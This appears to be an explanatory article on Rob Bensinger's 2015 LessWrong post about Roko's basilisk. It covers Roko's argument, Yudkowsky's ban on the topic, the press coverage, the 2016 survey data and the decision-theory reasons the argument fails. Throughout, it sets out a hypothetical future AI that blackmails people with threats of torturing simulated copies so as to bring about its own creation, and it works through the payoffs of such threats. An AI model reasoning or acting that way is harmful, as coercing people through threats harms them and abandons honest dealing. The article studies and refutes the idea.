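# Rob Bensinger's "A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk"

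## What did Roko post in 2010, and why was the topic banned?

*A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* is a short post that Rob Bensinger published on the website LessWrong on 5 October 2015. It corrects popular accounts of Roko's basilisk, a 2010 argument that a future artificial intelligence would have reason to punish people who foresaw it and did too little to bring it about. Bensinger's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had a stake in the dispute because it was the organisation of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had banned the topic from LessWrong.

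LessWrong is a community blog that Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Its users discuss rationality, decision theory and AI, and anyone who has earned a few points from other users' votes can post there. MIRI, which was called the Singularity Institute (SIAI) in 2010, works on making very powerful AI safe. Many of its supporters expected that an AI able to improve itself would one day far exceed human intelligence, an event they called the singularity. Such an AI might destroy humanity, which made it an "existential risk", or it might protect humanity from every other existential risk. Yudkowsky had proposed that a protective AI should follow humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV), which is what humanity would want if it knew more and reasoned better.

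### The altruist's burden

In July 2010 a prolific LessWrong contributor who wrote as Roko posted *Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden*, which is still online. It borrows an idea from the economics of politics, that a small group with a lot at stake will usually beat a large public whose members each have little at stake. Roko applied this to charity, arguing that someone who gives heavily to the most effective causes helps billions of strangers by a tiny amount each, at the expense of a few friends, partners and children. The strangers never notice, but the friends and partners do and retaliate.

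As evidence, Roko cited some psychology studies on status and spending, his own worsening relations with his family, and someone important in the existential risk movement whose partner wanted them to do less of that work for the sake of the relationship. He thought the best amount to donate, for society, was almost everything one had, and that anyone who gave that much would suffer for it in their private life.

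### The post of 23 July

The follow-up, on 23 July, was titled "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". Yudkowsky soon deleted it, and most later readers have known it through extracts in the LessWrong wiki article on the basilisk (from here on, the wiki page), which Bensinger's post announced, and in *Roko's basilisk*, a longer RationalWiki article. RationalWiki is a volunteer-written site whose editors were openly scornful of LessWrong. The two extracts match word for word where they overlap, which suggests they are accurate. RationalWiki's paraphrases deserve more caution. According to its article, the earlier post described SIAI donors whose partners threatened to leave them for giving away the couple's money, but the surviving text mentions one unnamed person and no money.

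Roko's argument starts from an AI that has turned out well and pursues CEV. Such an AI would want to prevent deaths, and according to RationalWiki, more than 150,000 people die each day without it. The sooner it exists, the more people it saves. Donations to reducing existential risk make its arrival more likely, so it has reason to want those donations to have been as large as possible.

By the time the AI exists, however, it cannot change how much people donated in the past. Roko addressed this problem with acausal trade, an idea LessWrong users were already discussing. In acausal trade, agents who cannot affect each other make an exchange by each acting on a prediction of what the other will do. A donor in 2010 can predict how a future AI would treat people who gave too little, and give more if they expect punishment. The expected punishment would then increase donations decades before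 anyone builds the AI. When the exchange relies on a threat instead of an offer, as it does here, it is called acausal blackmail.

But a clear-headed donor will ignore the expectation unless it is well founded. So Roko supposed that the AI "may have precommitted to punish all potential donors" who knew about existential risks and gave less than 100% of their disposable income. To precommit is to bind oneself in advance to an act that may bring no benefit when the time comes. Critics have mostly attacked his suggestion that CEV might lead an AI to do this "if it were an acausal decision-maker".

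The donors might be long dead by then. According to RationalWiki, Roko answered that the AI could simulate them, first to predict what they would do and then to punish the simulated person. This would frighten only people who regard a simulated copy as themselves. Yudkowsky had defended that view, and RationalWiki's editors thought many of the worried readers shared it.

A threat can only influence someone who is aware of it. People who had never thought about existential risk were therefore safe, and Roko pictured the future as "a world of fun and plenty" for them and "a living hell" for perhaps the less generous half of the people who had tried to help. He added that the AI would be "even more likely to want to punish" a reader who considered giving more just in case. According to the wiki page, this is because a person who has considered the argument can better model the AI in their head,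 which makes them a better target for its threats. Roko granted that this would be unjust, called it "oh-so-very utilitarian", and meant the argument as an objection to CEV.

If Roko was right, reading his post put the reader in danger, which explains the name. In David Langford's 1988 science fiction story "BLIT", a basilisk is an image that destroys the mind of anyone who looks at it, and a commenter under Roko's post pointed out the likeness. The general term for information that can do harm simply by being known or spread is "information hazard". The phrase "Roko's basilisk" came later, and RationalWiki traces it to a LessWrong user in early 2011.

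### The lottery ticket

The post's title refers to a way out, and RationalWiki's article is the only source for this part of the account. The scheme relies on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which the universe constantly branches and every physically possible outcome happens in some branch. If you buy a lottery ticket, a version of you wins in some branch. If you have firmly precommitted to donate all the winnings to AI research, that version donates a fortune. Roko thought this would count as keeping your side of the acausal bargain in every branch, including those where you lost only the price of a ticket. It would also relieve the altruist's burden, since family and friends would hardly notice the expense. When a commenter asked whether he was really doing this, Roko answered "sure".

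Most retellings leave out the scheme, although it was the part Roko advertised. People instead remembered a remark he made in passing. He wrote that one might think nobody could take the possibility of punishment seriously enough to act on it, but one person at SIAI had been "severely worried by this, to the point of having terrible nightmares". He did not name the person. RationalWiki adds that Roko was an intern at SIAI at the time and that people there were already discussing something like the basilisk. It also points to a LessWrong post from that March in which Stuart Armstrong introduced acausal blackmail, an idea he credited to a talk by Yudkowsky at an SIAI workshop. On that account, Roko was writing up and extending an existing worry.

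### Yudkowsky's reply and the ban

Yudkowsky replied in the comments, and the wiki page reproduces his reply. He quoted the sentence about nightmares, said he did not usually talk like this, and continued, "Listen to me very closely, you idiot." In the next paragraph, written mostly in capital letters, he said that people must not think in detail about superintelligences that are considering whether to blackmail them, because only such thinking could give a superintelligence a motive to carry out the blackmail.

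More calmly, he then gave what he considered the obvious policy: "engage in all positive acausal trades and ignore all attempts at acausal blackmail". He said nobody had yet formally proved that this would work, and that people should leave the subject alone until somebody did. He said he was banning the post to avoid giving people "horrible nightmares" and to avoid giving distant superintelligences a reason to follow through on threats against anyone foolish enough to study them closely. He doubted that anyone that foolish knew enough for the threat to work, and added that he was not sure he knew enough himself. He ended the comment by calling the post stupid and explaining to confused readers that Roko had done something that "potentially gives superintelligences an increased motive to do extremely evil things".

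According to RationalWiki, Yudkowsky deleted the post and its whole discussion within four hours. He left a notice in its place saying that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". That alone would justify removing it, he wrote, even if everything in the post was false, "which is hopefully the case". He asked users to drop the subject and warned that he would remove any further comments on it. Users had evidently not liked the post much before it was deleted. On the page of Roko's earlier article, somebody asked how its score had gone from −8 to +8, and another user replied that the −8 had belonged to a related article, since deleted, which was very probably the basilisk post.

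Yudkowsky banned the topic but did not ban Roko. In the comments below his 2015 post, Bensinger first wrote that Yudkowsky had banned Roko, but corrected this after a reader recalled that Roko had deleted his own account shortly afterwards. According to RationalWiki, too, Roko left voluntarily. He came back briefly some months later to say that he wished he had "never learned about any of these ideas" and had never followed the link that first led him to think about the singularity. He estimated the chance of the harm he had in mind at about 1 in 500, so he still took it seriously.

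### Why Yudkowsky did it

Yudkowsky gave a fuller explanation on Reddit years later, which both Bensinger's post and the wiki page quote at length. He admitted that he had been "caught flatfooted in surprise" and had "very foolishly yelled" at Roko. Roko's conduct shocked him more than his argument did. Roko believed he had found a thought that would get people tortured for having it, and he promptly posted it on the public internet. Given what he believed, that was an awful thing to do to his readers.

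Yudkowsky wrote that it had never crossed his mind that Roko might be right about CEV. He had automatically treated the post as one example of a large class of similar ideas, and he worried that another idea in the class might survive the obvious objections. He reasoned that because none of these ideas could do a reader any good, it hardly mattered how improbable the harm was. He compared posting the argument to the actions of the vandals in Langford's story, who spray the deadly image on walls in the hope that a stranger will look. He thought he had made a further mistake by shouting without adding "lengthy disclaimers" that he did not believe in Roko's scenario.

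In a comment below his post, Bensinger identified three motives in Yudkowsky's statements: Yudkowsky wanted to spare other readers the kind of distress Roko had reported, he feared that some variant of the argument might work, and he was outraged at Roko. The first and third are easy to confirm from Yudkowsky's 2010 writing, since the reply and the notice both mention psychological harm and the outrage is obvious. The evidence for the second depends more on the later account. In the 2010 reply, Yudkowsky asked for formal proof before anyone relaxed, but he did not distinguish Roko's version from possible variants, and he referred to "a genuinely dangerous thought". Anyone who read only the reply could fairly conclude that he found the basilisk itself alarming, and people still argue about how far he did.

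### Five years of publicity

The ban lasted until October 2015, a little over five years. RationalWiki describes moderators going through old threads and leaving rows of "comment deleted". One user protested by threatening to email right-wing bloggers each time a post was deleted, which might encourage harmful regulation and so raise existential risk very slightly, but Yudkowsky did not give in. About two and a half years into the ban, he opened a Reddit thread where people could discuss the basilisk without moderation. The ban had also weakened on LessWrong by 2014, when a joke about the basilisk in the webcomic *xkcd* prompted a thread there, *xkcd on the AI box experiment*. It drew more than 200 comments, many of them about the basilisk and some by Yudkowsky.

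A few months after the deletion, according to the wiki page, an anonymous editor added a passage about it to RationalWiki's article on LessWrong. The editor wrote that the idea was so horrible that Yudkowsky had to censor it for everyone's sanity, and added, "Yes they really do believe that." The editor had inferred this from Yudkowsky's reply. The passage grew into its own article, which was the main public source on the affair for several years because the people best placed to correct it could not discuss the subject on their own site.

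RationalWiki's editors, on the other side of the quarrel, give much the same account. They recall that their site was "about the only place on the Internet talking about it at all", and that distressed LessWrong readers began emailing them for help, so they added a section of advice to their article. They also observed that the deleted threads had been full of counterarguments, so the ban kept the refutations from the people who were frightened. That was a bad result for a measure meant partly to prevent distress.

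In June 2014 a post on the discussion site MetaFilter, *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm*, introduced the basilisk in sentences lifted almost unchanged from RationalWiki's article. *Slate* ran its own piece the following month. In the *xkcd* thread, one LessWrong user noted that RationalWiki's page was "pretty solidly on top of google search" and suggested that LessWrong publish what its members actually thought. Another replied to complaints about RationalWiki's accuracy by saying that Yudkowsky had no standing to object because he had kept the primary source off LessWrong. A user answering a newcomer's question in *Where can I read about the Roko's Basilisk drama* (2022) still blamed that search ranking for what journalists wrote. The anthropologist Beth Singler, in her scholarly article *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, also had to cite RationalWiki's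 copy for the text of Roko's post.

LessWrong published its own account on the wiki page in October 2015. Bensinger hoped people would then rely less on "speculation or reconstruction", and he explained in the post announcing the page what he thought the reconstructions had got wrong.

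## Which claims does Bensinger's post correct, and do the corrections hold?

Bensinger says that most LessWrong users never accepted Roko's argument, that Roko was not using it to raise money, and that academics take the underlying question in decision theory seriously. He aimed these corrections mainly at RationalWiki and an article in *Slate*. The evidence supports all three, although he overstated how far Roko opposed MIRI's work.

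### Did LessWrong users believe the argument?

Bensinger wrote that Roko's arguments "weren't generally accepted by other Less Wrong users". Almost any user could post on the site, so an article there showed only that one person had written it. He added that other commenters quickly rejected Roko's basic points. He also noticed that people who bring up the basilisk elsewhere seldom care much about Roko's specific claims and soon move on to Yudkowsky's ban or to older ideas such as CEV.

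Bensinger's main target was David Auerbach's July 2014 *Slate* article, "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". He quoted its description of LessWrong users as "freaked out by Roko's Basilisk" and its suggestion that belief in the basilisk "may simply be a 'referendum on autism'". He took Auerbach to mean that a significant number of users accepted the argument, and did so because they were autistic. He objected that Auerbach had glossed over how many users, if any, believed it.

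Both quotations are accurate, but they look a little different in context. "Freaked out" comes from the headline, as Singler's citation of the article shows, and Auerbach may not have written it. Auerbach chose to print the autism line, but he attributed it to a friend with the words "as a friend put it", which Bensinger left out. He then moved on to what he considered a more serious issue, the money and prestige that Yudkowsky and other transhumanists were attracting. Auerbach also explained the ban much as Yudkowsky did, writing that Yudkowsky censored the basilisk because he thought the idea was dangerous, not because he expected the basilisk to exist.

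Bensinger's complaint about the number of believers is fair. Auerbach wrote that "at least some of the LessWrong members" held all the beliefs that the argument requires, but he did not name or count any. Near the top of his article, he promised readers something that "some very influential and wealthy scientists and techies believe". He also wrote that Yudkowsky had reported that Roko gave several users nightmares and brought them to the point of breakdown. Yudkowsky's surviving comments from 2010 are milder and mention no breakdowns. According to the wiki page, other outlets repeated the claim that LessWrong users took the basilisk seriously, but cited only the moderators' own actions as evidence.

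The refutations came quickly, as Bensinger said, but they did not reassure everybody. The best evidence would be the comments under Roko's post. RationalWiki's editors, who had no wish to flatter LessWrong, describe them as containing "extensive refutation" of the idea. They also report that some commenters complained that reading the post had made them more likely to be punished, which makes little sense unless they found the reasoning at least partly convincing. Singler also describes uproar and anxiety on the forum.

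Later testimony also suggests that few people believed the argument. The wiki page quotes a LessWrong user called Gwern, who thought that "only a few LWers seem to take the basilisk very seriously" and was amused by critics who described the believers in detail without knowing any. In 2014 another user guessed that fewer than ten people believed the argument, while a larger number avoided the subject just in case, because of how Yudkowsky had reacted. RationalWiki's editors found that some of the people in distress were "fairly sure intellectually that it's a silly problem". They name one defender, MIRI's former advocacy director Michael Anissimov, who said in 2013 that people were foolish not to take the basilisk seriously.

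### The 2016 survey

The 2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey, whose results came out seven months after Bensinger's post, had a whole section on the basilisk because the organisers feared that one or two questions would only invite more speculation. "Diaspora" refers to the many readers who had left for other blogs, and only 13% of those who answered the question about LessWrong still read it regularly.

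| Question | Yes | Qualified yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have you ever felt any sort of anxiety about the basilisk? | 142 (8.8%) | 189 (11.8%), "only because I worry about everything" | 1,275 (79.4%) |
| Are you worrying about it now? | 29 (1.8%) | 60 (3.7%), for the same reason | 1,522 (94.5%) |
| Is Roko's argument correct? | 75 (5.1%) | 339 (23.1%), but its conclusions do not apply "for other reasons" | 1,055 (71.8%) |

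RationalWiki's editors reproduce only the answers about past anxiety. They point out that the respondents were self-selected, so the result isn't statistically valid, but still see it as evidence of a "non-negligible ongoing concern in the subculture". About a fifth of respondents had felt some anxiety, but the question counted even a moment of it, and most of the worry was brief. Of the 804 people who said how long they had ever spent worrying about the basilisk, 711 chose an hour or less and 13 chose a month or more.

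Anxiety is also a poor measure of acceptance, because an argument can frighten people who don't believe it. This seems to have happened to the distressed readers who wrote to RationalWiki. The question of whether the argument is correct is a better test of Bensinger's claim, and about one in twenty respondents answered it with a plain yes.

Even that figure may be too high. Eight of the 75 had said earlier in the survey that they had heard of the basilisk but didn't know what it was. A few respondents to almost any survey will choose an absurd answer, and the analyst who wrote up the results regretted not including a control question to measure this. Only about half of the 75 thought arguments like Roko's were dangerous for reasons of decision theory, which is odd if they really believed that a future AI would punish them for having heard of such an argument.

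The 339 people who gave a qualified yes are harder to classify, because they apparently thought the reasoning worked on its own terms but something else prevented the conclusion from applying. A critic could count them as accepting Roko's logic, but even then more than seven in ten respondents rejected it. Some believers might have hidden their view out of embarrassment, but the analyst found only eight people who had skipped the opening basilisk question and then answered the one right after the section. A 2016 survey of volunteers cannot establish what users thought in 2010, but nothing in it suggests that the community had accepted the argument.

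The same survey can be used to check the "referendum on autism" claim. Autistic respondents were more likely than others to have felt anxious about the basilisk, but respondents with anxiety disorders or obsessive-compulsive disorder were much more likely to. One commenter on Bensinger's post had the impression that the person the basilisk had upset most was prone to anxiety and obsession and probably not autistic.

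Bensinger's corrections do not refute a more careful criticism. RationalWiki's editors accept that neither LessWrong nor Yudkowsky endorses the basilisk, but say that both "advocate almost all of the premises that add up to it". A commenter on Bensinger's post similarly argued that users had rejected Roko's exact version, but that many had found something like it plausible, and that Yudkowsky had found it plausible enough to ban the topic. Bensinger replied that LessWrong users did hold unusual views about AI and decision theory, which critics were free to think wrong, but that this did not mean the users had panicked about blackmail from the future. This reply answers Auerbach well, but it is weaker against the commenter, because Yudkowsky has said he was afraid some variant of the argument might work.

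### Bensinger's verdict on the ban

Bensinger put much of the blame for the myth on LessWrong. Outsiders inferred that users were frightened mainly from the deletion of Roko's post, and the ban on discussing it left journalists and wiki editors to work from what he called "a stew of rumors and partly-understood forum logs".

He then argued that Yudkowsky's strategy was bad whether or not Roko's argument could be fixed. If it seemed plausible that someone could fix it, Yudkowsky should not have loudly scolded Roko in a public thread and made an example of him. If that did not seem plausible, or stopped seeming plausible after a bit more analysis, keeping the ban was an ineffective way to teach people to handle real information hazards carefully.

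This is frank criticism from an employee of Yudkowsky's own institute, but neither half of Bensinger's argument would count against removing the post without comment and allowing discussion again once the danger looked remote. In the comments, Bensinger attributed the outburst to the ordinary anger people feel when they see someone break what they take to be a social norm, and wrote that "anger plus time pressure causes hasty dumb decisions". He hoped that Yudkowsky would have acted differently if he had thought the risk was severe. Yudkowsky seems to agree that he handled it badly, and RationalWiki's article quotes him calling the removal of the post "a huge mistake".

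One commenter doubted that the affair proves anything about censorship in general, since people only hear about the attempts that fail. The commenter said that a bot on Reddit's technology forum had removed every post about Tesla for more than a year before anyone noticed. That may be right about silent moderation, but Yudkowsky's moderation was conspicuous, and the lesson the wiki page draws from it is that someone who holds a serious information hazard should be careful about suppressing it visibly.

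### Was Roko asking for donations?

Bensinger next corrects the claim that Roko was trying to get people to donate to "Friendly AI" research, Yudkowsky's name for work on an AI that reliably preserves human values. On Bensinger's reading, Roko argued that people should never build an AI that follows CEV, because it would torture those who did not donate.

Bensinger quoted three outlets that reversed Roko's argument, presenting it as a reason to support or appease a future AI. RationalWiki's article at the time introduced the basilisk as a futurist version of Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that people should live as believers because heaven and hell outweigh anything they give up on earth. The article called the basilisk "an argument used" to suggest that people should adopt certain ideas about the singularity "or even donate money to them". The website Outer Places attributed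 to Roko the claim that "we should all be working to appease an omnipotent AI". *Business Insider* gave the moral of the story as "You better help the robots make the world a better place", because otherwise they would kill you.

Bensinger traced the mistake to confusing "P implies Q" with "P, therefore Q." The first means only that if P is true, Q is true, while the second also asserts P and concludes that Q is true. Someone who asserts only "P implies Q" may believe Q is false and be arguing against P, or may have no opinion about either. A tenant who says "if we sign this lease, the landlord can evict us whenever he likes" is probably warning against signing.

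Bensinger did not say what P and Q stand for in Roko's case, but P can be read as "an AI should follow CEV" and Q as "it should punish people who knew about existential risk and gave too little". Roko thought that P implied Q, and he rejected P because he found Q unacceptable. In the popular version, he accepts both and tells his readers to donate.

The confusion probably comes partly from assuming that the AI must exist, and not only from a slip in logic. RationalWiki's editors describe it as "hypothetical, but inevitable". If it is certain to exist, people can only decide whether to obey it, and the argument does become something like Pascal's wager. But Roko was discussing a proposal that people could still change. Bensinger suggested other reasons for the misreading: Roko's argument was dense, part of it was in the comments, and people tend to interpret a strange idea in terms of the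 nearest religious one.

The comments contain the clearest evidence for Bensinger's reading. A user called Gerard objected that threats of torture would bring "a bloodthirsty pitchfork-wielding mob" to SIAI's gates rather than donations. Roko answered, "Right, and I am on the side of the mob with pitchforks." He added that the goal proposed for a Friendly AI should change from CEV to "something that can't use negative incentives on x-risk reducers", meaning people working or donating to reduce existential risk.

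Roko's post is less clear than his comments. In the part that RationalWiki's article reproduces, he called the punishment unjust but also considered giving more to avoid it, and he presented the lottery ticket as the solution. Buying the ticket is a way to satisfy the AI cheaply, so proposing it assumes that somebody will build the AI. A reader who saw only the post could reasonably have missed that Roko was arguing against CEV.

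"The opposite" is therefore too strong, because it would mean asking people to stop funding Friendly AI. Roko joked about the mob, but he asked for the AI to have a different goal, one that would protect the donors. The wiki page states his conclusion more exactly: people should never build a powerful AI that reasons like a utilitarian and optimises for humanity's extrapolated values.

Bensinger's reading doesn't explain why Roko published the argument, since by Roko's own reasoning, keeping quiet would have protected everyone. When a reader discussed this with him in the comments, Bensinger guessed that Roko may not have taken the argument very seriously, or may have wanted a shocking example to unsettle readers who were used to dismissing objections to utilitarianism. Bensinger noted the irony that, in the second case, Roko would have exposed his readers to a risk for the greater good,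 which is the sort of reasoning Roko was criticising.

### How the claim about money spread

Bensinger thought other sites had picked up the mistake from RationalWiki. He called this "citogenesis", *xkcd*'s word for how an unsourced wiki statement comes to look like an established fact once other writers repeat it. RationalWiki wrote of "an argument used" without specifying who had used it, and Bensinger complained that nobody ever cited an example. He presented this history as a reconstruction that might be wrong.

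RationalWiki's article is a plausible source for the Outer Places and *Business Insider* accounts, given how heavily other sites relied on it, but the passages Bensinger quoted do not prove it. Neither passage mentions money, which was the most damaging part of RationalWiki's version. *Slate* is another possible source, because Auerbach's article there also presented readers with a choice between helping the AI and suffering. However, Auerbach's AI is "somewhat malevolent", while *Business Insider*'s robots want to improve the world, which is closer to RationalWiki's account and to Roko's.

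The claim about money matters most because, as Bensinger pointed out, accusing someone of using a bad argument to extort money is far more serious than saying he owns a blog where somebody once posted one. The 2016 survey has some evidence on this. Respondents who thought Roko's argument was correct were about twice as likely as others to have donated to MIRI. But they gave $6,601 in total, roughly 5% of all reported donations, and they made up roughly 5% of the people who answered the question. Respondents who had worried about the basilisk were also about twice as likely to donate. The analyst suspected that people capable of worrying about it were already worried about AI in general and donated for that reason, but the survey data could not separate the two motives. The analyst also warned that a single dishonest answer about money could distort the totals.

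None of this is evidence that anyone at MIRI used the argument to raise funds, and the analyst challenged people who believed this to produce evidence. The argument would have been a strange fundraising pitch, because Roko meant it as an objection to a goal that MIRI's own founder had proposed.

### Do experts dismiss the question?

Bensinger's last point is about how writers present a subject that is new to their readers. He wrote that what counts as correct decision-making is an open question in philosophy and computer science, including how to describe precommitment formally. Academics disagree in particular about Newcomblike problems, in which another party's behaviour depends on a prediction of your decision. He didn't object to an informal tone, but he thought that a writer who dismisses such questions as silly should not give the impression that working decision theorists dismiss them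 too. He said the same about long-term risks from AI and about machine ethics.

He compared this to writing about string theory, the contested attempt in physics to explain all particles and forces as tiny vibrating strings. Suppose someone writes a devastating critique of the theory for readers new to it, and the only supporters who appear in the critique are commenters on a hobbyist physics forum. Even if the critique were entirely correct, its readers would come away wrongly believing that professional physicists have no interest in the theory.

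*Slate* does better by this standard than Bensinger's complaint suggests. Auerbach wrote several paragraphs about Newcomb's paradox, the puzzle that Newcomblike problems are named after, and said that it "has baffled no end of decision theorists" and remains unresolved. He also described Yudkowsky as a prominent contributor to academic discussions of decision theory. Auerbach was less fair to timeless decision theory (TDT), Yudkowsky's account of rational choice. He introduced it as an "article of faith in the LessWrong ethos" and didn't mention that academics had proposed rival answers to the same problems.

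The complaint fits RationalWiki better. In a 2021 copy, its article opens by quoting the investor Marc Andreessen, who says the smartest people he knows in AI regard outsiders' "scaremongering" as lunacy. The editors call Newcomb's paradox a "rather contrived scenario", but acknowledge that philosophers have theories about it.

They also object that Yudkowsky's long paper on TDT puts off the formal statement of the theory, so "the theory does not yet exist". The string theory comparison does not answer this objection. TDT was also largely the work of one man outside the universities, unlike string theory, which professional physicists developed. The wiki page itself names causal decision theory, which tells people to choose the act with the best effects, as the most popular theory among working decision theorists. Academics can take the problem seriously without taking Yudkowsky's solution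 seriously, and a journalist could fairly report both facts. Bensinger's correction covers only the problem, and he did not defend Roko's use of it. His strongest praise for the original post was that it might have some teaching value as "an unsuccessful but imaginative stab" at showing how current theories of rationality break down.

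## Why does Roko's argument fail?

In *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, Bensinger calls Roko's argument unsuccessful but doesn't explain why. His reasons are in the comments below the post, mostly in replies to a user called V_V, and in the LessWrong wiki page. The best reason is that the AI would gain nothing by carrying out its threat, because nobody living before it can tell whether it will.

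### Cooperating with a copy

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the wiki page's version, they get $10 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other player gets nothing. Whatever the other player does, defecting pays more ($15 instead of $10, or $1 instead of nothing). If both players defect for this reason, they get $1 each instead of the $10 each they would have gotten by cooperating.

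Now suppose the other player is an exact copy of you. You will both make the same move, so you each get $10 if you cooperate and $1 if you defect. Causal decision theory (CDT) still recommends defecting, because your choice doesn't cause your copy's choice and CDT therefore treats the copy's move as fixed. Yudkowsky's theory, TDT, also takes into account the link between two decisions that come from the same reasoning. Two TDT players can therefore cooperate if each knows the other is running TDT, knows that the other knows it, and so on.

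Bensinger argued in the comments that partly similar players, and not just exact copies, can have reason to cooperate if the gain is large enough. With the payoffs above, and counting the correlation in full, cooperating has a higher average payoff once the chance of matching moves exceeds 62.5%.

Newcomb's problem replaces the copy with a predictor. A player can take only a closed box, or also take a second box that holds $1,000. The predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it predicted that the player would leave the $1,000 behind. CDT recommends taking both boxes, because the choice can't change what is already in the closed box. TDT recommends "one-boxing", or taking only the closed box, because players who reason that way usually find the million. Updateless decision theory (UDT), which the cryptographer Wei Dai developed later, also recommends one-boxing. Under UDT, an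 agent chooses a whole policy in advance instead of one act at a time.

### Alice and Bob

The wiki page restates Roko's argument with two agents, Alice (the donor) and Bob (the AI). Alice lives before Bob exists but knows his source code. Bob will do things she likes if she left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she didn't. If Alice is certain that Bob will exist, she seems to have no choice but to pay. Her accurate model of Bob is in effect a copy of him, so her prediction and his behaviour are linked, like the moves of two copies of one agent in a prisoner's dilemma.

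Some invented numbers make the incentives easier to follow:

| Outcome | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Alice pays | −5 | +10 |
| Alice refuses and Bob punishes her | −20 | −1 |
| Alice refuses and Bob does nothing | 0 | 0 |

If Alice is sure Bob will punish her for refusing, she pays, since losing 5 is better than losing 20. But if Bob follows causal decision theory, he will never punish her. By the time he exists, she has already paid or refused, so he would lose 1 by punishing her and wouldn't change her choice. Alice can see this in his code, so she refuses.

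A Bob who follows TDT or UDT may reason differently. Alice's prediction depends on what his code does, so he gets 10 if he is the kind of agent that punishes and 0 if he isn't. He never has to take the loss from punishing her, because she pays. Roko's argument works up to this point.

The argument stops working if Alice cannot read Bob's code and has to guess whether he would punish her for not paying. If sixty out of a hundred Alices are frightened enough to pay, a Bob who was bluffing ends up with 600, while a Bob who punishes the other forty ends up with 560. The punishment brings in no extra money, because the Alices decided without being able to tell which kind of Bob they faced.

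The blackmail also fails if Alice can read the code but has a firm policy of refusing. If Bob knows this, he loses 1 by punishing her and nothing by leaving her alone, so he has no reason to become a punisher. The wiki page recommends such a policy because blackmailers will mostly leave alone anyone who credibly commits to never giving in. The drawback is that Alice must be willing to lose 20 if she meets a Bob who punishes her anyway.

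### Bensinger's exchange with V_V

V_V thought Roko's argument was basically correct if a future AI could torture people even after their deaths, had utilitarian values, and would one-box in Newcomb's problem. V_V believed Yudkowsky accepted all three premises, and asked whether he was lying when he said the argument was wrong. Bensinger replied with four reasons why the argument fails.

He argued that an agent that can commit to carrying out threats should also be able to commit to ignoring them. V_V objected that humans cannot reliably precommit, and that the advantage goes to whoever commits first. For example, Alice might resolve to ignore Bob's threats, but this is useless if Bob has already resolved to ignore her resolution. V_V added that living earlier would not help Alice, because she could foresee that Bob would reason this way.

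Bensinger accepted that humans don't follow any decision theory consistently, and that some people give in to ordinary blackmail while others resist. But he said Roko would have to show either that rationality requires giving in or that some known human weakness makes it inevitable, and Roko had shown neither. This is a fair point about the burden of proof, but it doesn't settle whether the AI or the human gets to commit first.

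Bensinger also argued that a superintelligent AI would rather trick people into expecting torture than spend resources torturing them. V_V thought this contradicted the premise that the AI one-boxes, since bluffing is like persuading the predictor to fill the closed box and then taking both. Bensinger answered that agents one-box in Newcomb's problem only because the puzzle rules out fooling the predictor. In Roko's scenario, the predictor is a human trying to guess what a superintelligence will do, and nothing guarantees the guess is right.

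Another commenter asked how people could know the threat was empty if the AI was clever enough to fool them. Bensinger replied that the AI could fool people once it existed, but his own mental model of it was too crude to fool him. His point that the AI would be bluffing is the strongest of his four reasons, because it doesn't depend on anyone's willpower.

Bensinger's third reason was that rational agents have an incentive to punish blackmailers, so an AI that threatened people might make its own creation less likely. V_V took this to mean that the AI would have a built-in rule against blackmail, which a utilitarian AI would not have. Bensinger said he meant how other people and AIs would react. This reason is weaker because it depends on enough of them resisting.

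Finally, Bensinger said that MIRI had not endorsed the kind of utilitarianism that Roko assumed. V_V answered with "Shut up and multiply", a LessWrong slogan for adding up harms even when the result offends people's intuitions. Bensinger agreed that Yudkowsky considers two separate harms exactly twice as bad as one. But this does not settle how bad blackmail is, how strictly an AI should follow the principle, or whether an AI would ever find that torture did more good than harm. Yudkowsky thought that an AI which threatened torture would not be friendly, because threats and torture go against common human values. That is a good defence of coherent extrapolated volition, but it does not apply to an AI with worse values.

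### What a human can know about a future AI

In a 2014 Reddit comment that the wiki page reproduces, Yudkowsky put more weight on human ignorance. He conceded that the obvious objection, that punishing people for the past is pointless, relies on CDT, which his own theory and others challenge. But even two AIs that both want to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma need to know a lot about each other. He thought that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to become a target for this kind of blackmail, even if they tried. He said there were other obstacles but would not discuss them in case someone found a way around them, so nobody can judge that part of his case.

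Ignorance protects people because it removes the AI's motive to punish them. A donor who imagines a vengeful AI will be just as frightened whatever the real AI later does, so the real AI gains nothing by carrying out the threat. Auerbach's *Slate* article was partly wrong to say that the basilisk threatens only people who accept the theories behind it. Only the AI has to reason acausally. A donor who follows causal decision theory would also pay if they were sure of being punished for not paying, because paying would cause the AI to spare them.

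A small chance of torture is a reason to donate only if donating lowers the total risk from all possible AIs, and some AIs could punish people for giving in to blackmail. A worse punishment does lower the probability needed to justify paying. In the invented example, Alice should pay once she thinks the chance of punishment for refusing is above 25%. If the punishment were a million times worse, the threshold would drop to one in four million. Pascal's wager has the same structure, and philosophers have a standard reply called the "many gods" objection. There could be many gods with conflicting demands, and obeying one might anger another. Roko himself compared the basilisk to this problem in 2020.

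One commenter under Bensinger's post imagined AIs competing for supporters. An AI that only threatens people would lose supporters to one that also promises rewards. That AI would lose to one that asks for only a cent, which would in turn lose to one that makes no threats. Another user replied that the winner might be the best liar. If so, a donor has even less reason to rely on the promises or threats of any of these imagined AIs.

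### Functional decision theory and its critics

In 2017, Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares proposed functional decision theory (FDT), a successor to TDT. An FDT agent chooses the output of its decision procedure that would have the best results, including the effects on anyone who predicts that procedure.

In one example, a blackmailer has information that would cost both her and her victim $1 million if it came out. She can start a program that will publish it unless the victim sends her $1,000, and she starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. A victim who follows causal decision theory (CDT) pays after receiving the demand, since $1,000 is less than $1 million, and is therefore worth blackmailing. A victim who follows functional decision theory (FDT) refuses even after receiving the demand, because people who refuse hardly ever receive one.

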